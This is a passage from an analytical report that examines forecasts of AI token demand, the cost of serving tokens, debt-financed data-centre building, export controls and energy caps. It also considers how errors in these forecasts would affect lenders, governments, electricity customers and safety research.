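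Growth may have slowed for reasons mostly unrelated to total demand. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again.

### What Goldman Sachs expects by 2030

Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicts that the world will use 120 quadrillion tokens a month in 2030, 24 times as many as in 2026. Use would grow 2.2-fold a year. The bank's analysts simulated agents doing common jobs, such as booking travel and answering call-centre calls, and counted the tokens. They expect 12% of knowledge workers to use agents in 2030 and 37% in 2040.

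The forecast implies very heavy use by each of these workers. Kindig reports that about 101 of the 120 quadrillion tokens would come from agents. If there are a billion knowledge workers, 12% is 120 million people. If they accounted for all the agents' tokens, each would use about 28 million a day, slightly more than Meta's employees used in 2026. Consumers would use some of those tokens, so the figure for workers should be lower. Such heavy use is plausible for programmers, but most knowledge workers don't write software.

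The starting level may be too low. According to Kindig, Goldman Sachs put use in 2026 at 5.6 quadrillion tokens a month, while Kindig's own estimate was 11 quadrillion. Epoch AI cites an Exponential View estimate of 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month, and the summary of Exponential View's later research gives 30 quadrillion a month. Some of these estimates may differ because of their dates, since use would rise from 13 to 30 quadrillion in about four months if it grows tenfold a year. Even so, applying Goldman Sachs' 24-fold growth to the highest estimate would give 720 quadrillion tokens a month in 2030.

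The forecast for chat has a similar problem. Goldman Sachs expects queries to AI models to grow 40% a year and reach 11 billion a day by 2030. That implies about 2.9 billion a day in 2026. ChatGPT alone handles 2.5 to 3 billion, which would leave few or none for its competitors.

### Chat users and agents

These forecasts and measurements use very different amounts per person. The table includes both input and output tokens.

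| Person or task | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| Average ChatGPT user | 14,000 |
| Agent working for one employee in 2028 (Azhar and colleagues) | 2 million |
| AI work equal to a human workday | 12 million |
| Meta employee | 24 million |
| Worker using agents in 2030 (implied by Goldman Sachs) | up to 28 million |
| Engineer at Apple's spending limit | 130–650 million |

The range for Apple depends on whether the engineer uses Claude Opus 4.7 or the cheaper Kimi K2.6.

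With differences this large, the total number of users is a poor guide to demand. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) reported 1.6 million weekly users of Codex, its agent for programmers. If each used as many tokens as a Meta employee, they would use 38 trillion a day. ChatGPT's 191 million daily users, at 14,000 tokens each, would use less than 3 trillion. Codex users probably don't all use as much as Meta employees, but even at a tenth of that rate they would use more than all of ChatGPT's daily users.

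The number of chat users can't grow much more in any case. Sacra reports that in August 2026 ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users and Google's Gemini app over a billion monthly ones. Many people presumably use both, so adding the two figures would count some people twice. Neither figure could grow tenfold without exceeding the world's population, so most future growth has to come from use per user. Use per user was already rising in 2025, when the Gemini app's users grew by 44% in one quarter while their queries tripled, so queries per user roughly doubled.

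Counting agents instead of people doesn't solve the problem. In one of Anthropic's research projects, about 950 agents searched biological data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. If this total includes input, nine Meta employees use as many in a day. Kindig cites Anthropic's figure that systems of several agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and a Stanford estimate of 1,000 times as many for agents that write code. The multiple depends on the job, so a forecaster who uses one for all agents could be wrong by a factor of almost 70.

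Early heavy users also distort the average, as they did for mobile phones. Anthropic earned 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026 from 11,900 large customers, who paid an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid an average of around $230. The average over all customers is about $880, so a forecast that applied it to another 10 million small customers would be almost four times too high. The number of customers also understates the number of people who can use Claude, since one accounting firm has made it available to more than 470,000 employees.

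### What a token measures

A token measures an amount of text, not computing or useful work. Output tokens generally cost more to produce than input tokens, and a large model uses more computing per token than a small one. Anthropic's prices in late 2026, in dollars per million tokens, give a rough idea of the differences.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 |
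| Fable 5.1 | 10 | 50 |

Suppose an agent sends Opus 5.5 a request with 25,000 input tokens and gets 1,000 back. At these prices the request costs 12 cents, 10 of them for input. If the provider has already processed 80% of the input and charges a tenth of the normal price for that part, the request costs 4.8 cents. The same request costs 2.4 cents on Sonnet 5.5 with this discount and 30 cents on Fable 5.1 without it. The cost of the same 26,000 tokens can therefore vary by a factor of more than 12.

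Most tokens in total counts are input tokens. Epoch AI estimated that Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second included about 130 million output tokens, assuming eight input tokens for each output token. Dividing Google's total by a chip's output speed would overestimate the number of chips ninefold.

The number of tokens per answer also changes. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these count as tokens. Kindig cites a study of OpenRouter's traffic in which these models' share of tokens rose from almost zero at the start of 2025 to around 60% near the end of the year. The average request also had four times as much input as in early 2024. A forecaster who counted only questions would have missed both changes.

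### Free and subsidised use

People use more of a service when they don't pay for each unit, as storage companies found with unlimited plans. Most consumers use AI chat for free, and many programmers pay a fixed monthly fee. Anthropic's most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month, while someone who used 24 million tokens a day and paid $1 per million would spend about $720 a month. Anthropic limits how much subscribers can use, and in 2026 it reduced those limits at busy times, so some subscribers would use more if they could.

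Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who paid for what they used, not from such plans. In the second quarter, its revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, including training, so its customers as a group more than covered that spending. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, had estimated that 44% of revenue that quarter would remain after the cost of serving customers. That estimate looks too low unless Anthropic had large serving costs other than computing.

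OpenAI has many more free users. According to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), it spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion. Revenue was 38% of spending, but customers paid a larger share of the cost of serving them, because most of the spending went on other things. If OpenAI had to charge free users or give them less, though, its current number of tokens per user would be a poor basis for a forecast.

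### Cheaper tokens

Forecasters disagree about how fast the cost of a token will fall. Gartner (2026), a research firm, predicts that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall over five years averages 37% a year. Goldman Sachs reports that the cost per token is now falling by 60 to 70% a year. If that continued for five years, the cost would fall by at least 99%.

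The choice between these rates determines whether Goldman Sachs' 24-fold growth in tokens requires more spending. Over four years, the total cost of serving them would change by:

*Gartner's rate: 24 × 0.63⁴ = 3.8*

*Goldman Sachs' rate, at 65% a year: 24 × 0.35⁴ = 0.36*

Spending would almost quadruple in the first case and fall by nearly two-thirds in the second, even though both assume the same number of users and the same tokens per user. Goldman Sachs does not say that costs will keep falling this fast until 2030. Providers may also use the savings to offer larger models, as they have before. The average token in 2030 would then cost more than a token from today's models would cost that year.

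The consulting firm Deloitte reports that demand for computing is expected to grow four- to fivefold every year to 2030, which is at least 256-fold over four years. If both this and the 24-fold growth in tokens are right, total computing per token, including training, would have to rise more than tenfold.

Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them. The summary of Exponential View's research reports that use rises 12 to 18% for each 10% cut in price, which is enough to raise total spending slightly. If the same relationship held for a 90% cut, use would grow 12- to 37-fold. But prices fell while models were improving and agents were spreading, so it is difficult to tell how much of the growth was due to price. Gartner expects providers to pass on only part of the savings to customers, and the most capable models to need many more tokens.

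### Training and research

User counts leave out the computing that companies need to develop models. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reports in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026) that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, or 56% of its total spending. This includes salaries as well as computing, but a forecast based only on ChatGPT's users would still miss a large part of the company's need for chips.

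Azhar and colleagues argued that serving users would soon take far more computing than training. They calculated that if 100 million people each gave Google's Gemini Ultra one medium-length task a day, serving them for 100 days would use as much computing as Google had needed to train the model. With a billion people, it would take ten days. But their comparison counts only the computing used to train one model once. Companies also run experiments, train models they never release and start on the next model while the last one is still new. Their spending on this work depends on competition and investors' funding, neither of which is proportional to the number of users.

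Forecasts that start from supply avoid this gap. S&P Global (2026) bases its forecast of spending on AI infrastructure on interviews with 163 suppliers, then checks it against surveys of users. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model that counts the chips companies have installed and plan to buy, converts them into tokens, and reconciles the result with an estimate of user demand. The model then divides future demand for hardware between training and serving users. Supply-based forecasts are a useful check on forecasts that count only users. But companies sometimes order more chips than they need, as cloud companies did with disks during the pandemic, and a model that reconciles supply with demand could count the surplus as demand.

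## What decisions rest on AI demand forecasts, and how much error they can bear

Lenders, governments and AI companies rely on forecasts of AI demand but need different things from them. A lender needs to know whether customers will pay enough within a few years. A government buying chips may care more about how much work the chips can do than about who would pay for it.

### How an error changes the date of a shortage

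Many decisions depend on when demand for computing will pass supply. If both grow at constant rates, the time until then is:

*years = ln(supply now ÷ demand now) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)*

An error in the estimate of today's demand shifts the date by:

*shift in years = ln(error) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)*

Epoch AI put demand growth at about tenfold a year and supply growth at 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would grow 2.94-fold a year. If use per user is ten times the forecast, demand passes supply 2.1 years earlier than expected. A twofold error shifts the date by only 0.6 years.

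Slower growth in demand makes the date much more sensitive. The table includes the 4.6-fold growth that Google reported for its paying customers. The table's last column assumes that the world's chips can now supply four times the demand.

| Yearly growth in demand | Shift from a twofold error (years) | Shift from a tenfold error (years) | Time until demand passes supply (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
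| 10-fold | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 4.6-fold | 2.3 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 3.4-fold | – | – | never |

In the last row, demand and supply grow at the same rate, so any surplus or shortage would persist. If demand grows more slowly than supply, a shortage eventually ends. Goldman Sachs expects the number of tokens to grow 2.2-fold a year until 2030. If demand grew at that rate and supply kept growing 3.4-fold a year, a shortage in which demand was twice supply would end in 1.6 years. An error in the forecast growth rate can therefore matter more than a tenfold error in the estimate of today's use.

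Supply growth is uncertain too. If a lack of electricity limited it to 2.5-fold a year, demand growing 4.6-fold a year would use up the spare capacity in 2.3 years instead of 4.6 years.

The formula compares supply with demand at today's prices. People can't use more computing than exists, so prices would rise or companies would limit use as the date approached. The longest shifts in the table also depend on growth rates staying constant for many years, which is very unlikely.

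### Borrowing to build data centres

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was making the global financial system more vulnerable. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds that year, over twice the 2025 amount. The Bank put their total debts and commitments at more than $4 trillion, and wrote that these could come under strain "if expectations around future AI revenues were revised down".

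Revenue is number of users × use per user × price per unit of use, and most capacity forecasts leave out price. If a provider sells three times as many tokens at a quarter of the price, its chips may be fully used while its revenue falls by 25%.

Lenders also need the revenue to arrive on time. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, included late profits among the risks, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8% to build a data centre and repays it in equal annual instalments of $2.5 billion over five years, about as long as its chips last. If the company expects to earn $3.2 billion a year after running costs, it can still make its payments if earnings fall up to 22% short, which would make the forecast 1.28 times actual earnings. Cisco's mobile forecasts for 2014 to 2016 were 1.4 to 1.6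 times the actual figures, and an error that large would put this company in default.

A delay of one year would do the same. The debt would grow to $10.8 billion, and the company would have to repay it in only four years, at $3.3 billion a year. If the data centre fills only when demand passes supply, a forecast that overestimates today's demand could put that date a year too early. The overestimate would have to be almost threefold if demand grows tenfold a year, but only 35% if demand grows 4.6-fold.

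AI companies and their suppliers reply that customers have already signed contracts. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* reports Amazon's chief executive as saying that its cloud capacity is largely sold out for 2027 and that it has sold "a good chunk" of 2028. The claim excludes EC2, Amazon's general service for renting computers. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, notes that analysts were trimming their forecasts of AI spending while companies that rent out chips reported customers lined up for years, and argues that both can be true.

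Spending can fall short for reasons other than weak demand. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four largest spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

A company can have plenty of customers and still be at risk. *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power* (Sean, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had a backlog of $132.5 billion in contracts. But only about 1.7 of the 4.6 gigawatts of power it had contracted were running, and its interest payments were four times its operating income. Customers were paying about $9 billion in advance to fund construction, which is only 7% of the backlog but is better evidence of demand than a promise to pay later.

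A contract also moves the forecasting problem to the customer. An AI developer that reserves chips for 2028 is betting on its own future revenue, or on investors who will cover its losses. Some buyers also need financial support from the seller. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, calculates that AI developers and smaller cloud companies that need such support accounted for $47.5 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre sales. Nvidia has been tightening the terms of that support. Sales that the seller helps to finance are weaker evidence of public demand for computing.

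The US Federal Reserve examined the same commitments. It counted more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started at seven technology companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. It also counted more than $2 trillion in contracts with minimum payments and in guarantees of assets' future value. The companies' ordinary debt was due to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The Bank of England's $4 trillion covers much the same obligations, so the two totals shouldn't be added.

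Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, object that the Fed's $3 trillion is an undiscounted maximum. A 15-year lease at $1 billion a year counts as $15 billion, although at 6% interest it is worth $9.7 billion today. They also found that most of the total was the companies' own leases and orders, and only about 4% was guarantees for other companies. This eases the fear that the companies have secretly insured other companies' projects. It is less reassuring about demand, because a company has to pay for its own leases even if it doesn't need the buildings.

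The companies could survive large losses more easily than some of their lenders could. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt of data-centre developers. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, utilities and private lenders. Much of that may be quite safe, since it includes loans to very profitable companies. But those companies are using up their cash. *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (中金在线, 2026) reports a Chinese broker's finding that cash investment by the four largest American spenders rose 108% in the third quarter, while their operating cash flow rose 10.4%. Microsoft was the only one of the four whose operating cash flow covered its investment.

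A fall in spending would also affect people who never lent to a data centre. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so that contribution would end even if spending levelled off at a record high. The Bank of England thinks heavy borrowing may already be raising interest rates for everyone else, which would be a cost even if the demand forecasts are right.

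The Bank called Britain's financial system resilient, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), and Bailey said AI investment was helping the British economy. Technology shares on the Nasdaq exchange had just lost over $4 trillion in a week without seriously disturbing other markets. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that the Bank also announced lower capital requirements for British banks, which could let them lend £175 billion more. But banks that have taken advantage of the lower requirements will have less capital to absorb losses if AI revenue disappoints.

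### Computing as national strategy

A government may want computing that no customer would pay for. It may need AI for its armed forces or for research, or want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Forecasts of chat users or company revenue are little help in deciding whether that computing is worthwhile. That decision depends on how much work the government wants done and how much computing each piece of work takes.

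Both are very uncertain. By Epoch AI's figures for medium-length requests, one recent Nvidia chip running Kimi K2.6 at full capacity can process about 4 billion tokens a day, counting input and output. If AI work equal to a human workday takes 12 million tokens, the chip does 330 workdays' worth every day. If the work is harder and takes 100 million tokens on a model that needs ten times as much computing per token, the chip does only four. A country with 100,000 chips could therefore have the equivalent of 33 million or 400,000 extra workers. A government that bought chips for a particular amount of work could be wrong by a factor of 80, however well it had predicted commercial demand.

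The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need to match the most advanced American AI. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, called the controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Both had commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wanted to sell to them.

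The timing formula gives a rough estimate of how far such controls can set a country back. If a country's computing capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, halving that capacity sets the country back by ln 2 ÷ ln 3.4, or about seven months. Cutting it to a tenth sets the country back 1.9 years. If the controls also slow growth to 2.5-fold a year, the country's capacity relative to what it would have been without them falls by a further 26% every year. So the effect on growth, which includes how quickly China learns to make its own chips, matters more over time than the number of chips blocked at the start.

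Commercial demand still affects how much the controls cost Nvidia. While Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, chips it can't sell in China go to other buyers. In a glut, the controls would reduce its sales.

Governments also set targets for their own computing. In January 2025 Britain said it would expand its public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030. If the world's capacity grew 3.4-fold a year for five years, it would grow about 450-fold, and Britain's public share would shrink by a factor of about 23 with a twentyfold expansion. That matters if the aim is to keep up with other countries or private companies, but much less if the aim is to give university researchers enough computing for experiments they have already planned.

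A strategic purchase is hard to judge afterwards, because there is no revenue to compare with the forecast. A government can make this easier by listing the jobs it wants done and measuring how much computing they take. It could also pay for the right to use commercial data centres in an emergency. This would probably be cheaper than owning chips that become outdated in a few years, but it works only if the data centres are in the government's own country or one it trusts.

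### Who gets computing when it is scarce

Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, companies will keep large models for valuable work such as programming, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Providers can also spread out demand. Anthropic, for example, has encouraged people to use its models at quiet times. If average demand is half of peak demand, spreading it evenly would let the same chips do up to twice as much work.

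Moving to a smaller model may not be a great loss. Kimi K2.6 costs less than a seventh as much per output token as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it scores about as well on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities as the best OpenAI model of August 2025. If efficiency keeps improving as quickly, people who could afford only the cheaper model would be less than a year behind. That lag may be fine for someone writing letters but a serious disadvantage for someone competing with a company that has the best model.

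These decisions depend mainly on how use varies between users. If the world's roughly 8 billion people shared the chips in Epoch AI's estimate equally, each would get about 63,000 output tokens a day from Kimi K2.6 with medium-length requests. One engineer at Apple's spending limit would use 400 of these shares. A small number of engineers could therefore cause a shortage for everyone else, and a forecast of average use would not show this.

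A government that promises its citizens free access to AI for years needs a more accurate forecast than a company that can change its usage limits within days. If the government budgets for the 14,000 tokens a day that an average ChatGPT user needs, and every citizen then gives an agent a full day's work, it will need about 860 times as many tokens as it budgeted for.

### Limits on computing and energy

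Some people want to slow or regulate AI through controls on computing or electricity, because governments can find data centres and power lines more easily than they can inspect software. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Unlike that rule, a limit on the electricity or chips that data centres use requires a forecast of users, because its effect depends on how much the data centres would otherwise have used.

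Forecasts of electricity use by American data centres in 2030 range from about 390 to 843 terawatt-hours. A cap of 500 terawatt-hours would have no effect if the lowest forecast is right, but would cut use by 41% if the highest is. A government that relied on the highest forecast might therefore think its cap had slowed AI even if use would have stayed below the cap anyway.

A cap on data centres' electricity use limits AI work less as efficiency improves. Suppose a government holds data centres to half the electricity they would otherwise use. If the work done with each kilowatt-hour quadruples every year, as Lovins estimates for AI, data centres make up for the lost electricity in six months. If efficiency improves only as fast as Koomey and colleagues found for computing hardware, this takes 2.6 years. To hold the amount of AI work constant, the government would have to keep lowering the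 cap, and it would need good data on efficiency to know by how much.

A cap on the total also doesn't determine which work stops. A company short of electricity could give free users less computing and keep training a more powerful model. Supporters of limits can answer that slowing everything still gives people more time to prepare, but opponents can reply that a national limit would send some of the work to countries with weaker rules.

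In November 2026, DCD reported that places across the United States had voted in local moratoria and other restrictions on data centres. Such limits may have more effect on where companies build than on how much, unless enough places adopt them.

### Too much or too little

The table compares what each group loses or gains if companies build far more computing than customers want, or far less.

| Group | Too much computing | Too little computing |
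|---|---|---|
| Lenders | defaults, secured on chips that quickly lose value | fewer loans to make, but safer existing ones |
| Electricity customers | higher bills for plants nobody needs | higher prices and a greater risk of power cuts |
| AI companies | idle chips and falling prices | lost sales and expensive short-term computing |
| States | money spent on chips that soon become outdated | less AI work and more dependence on other countries |
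| Safety work | cheaper computing for research, and for misuse | slower progress in dangerous systems, but less computing for research |

Electricity customers are in the worst position because they can lose whether demand forecasts are too high or too low, even though they did not choose to invest in AI. Deposits and minimum payments can shift some of the cost of overbuilding back to the companies that asked for the power.

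AI companies often have good reason to build more than they expect to need. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 a year to own and brings in $25,000 a year if customers use it. The company forgoes $15,000 in profit for each chip it lacks and loses $10,000 on each idle one, so it should build enough to have a 60% chance of meeting demand. If it can rent out unneeded chips for $6,000 each, it loses only $4,000 on each and should build enough for a 79% chance.

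That reasoning can fail when every company follows it. If they all overestimate demand, they will all try to rent out chips at the same time, and the price will fall well below $6,000, much as bandwidth prices did after the telecoms crash. A lender that assumes it can resell a bankrupt borrower's chips faces the same risk, because it would be selling during the glut that bankrupted the borrower.

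It isn't clear whether forecasting too little demand or too much is worse for safety work. A shortage of chips might slow the development of dangerous systems, but it might also take computing away from the people trying to make them safe. Suppose a company uses 70,000 chips for customers, 25,000 for training and 5,000 for safety research. If customer demand rises 5% and the company can't buy more chips, it needs to move 3,500 from other uses. Taking them all from safety research would leave that work with 70% fewer chips.

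A surplus would make it easier to give safety researchers the computing they want, but cheaper chips would also lower the cost of running models that anyone can download. The Bank of England warns that these models are already becoming cheaper to run, and that malicious users can remove their safeguards.
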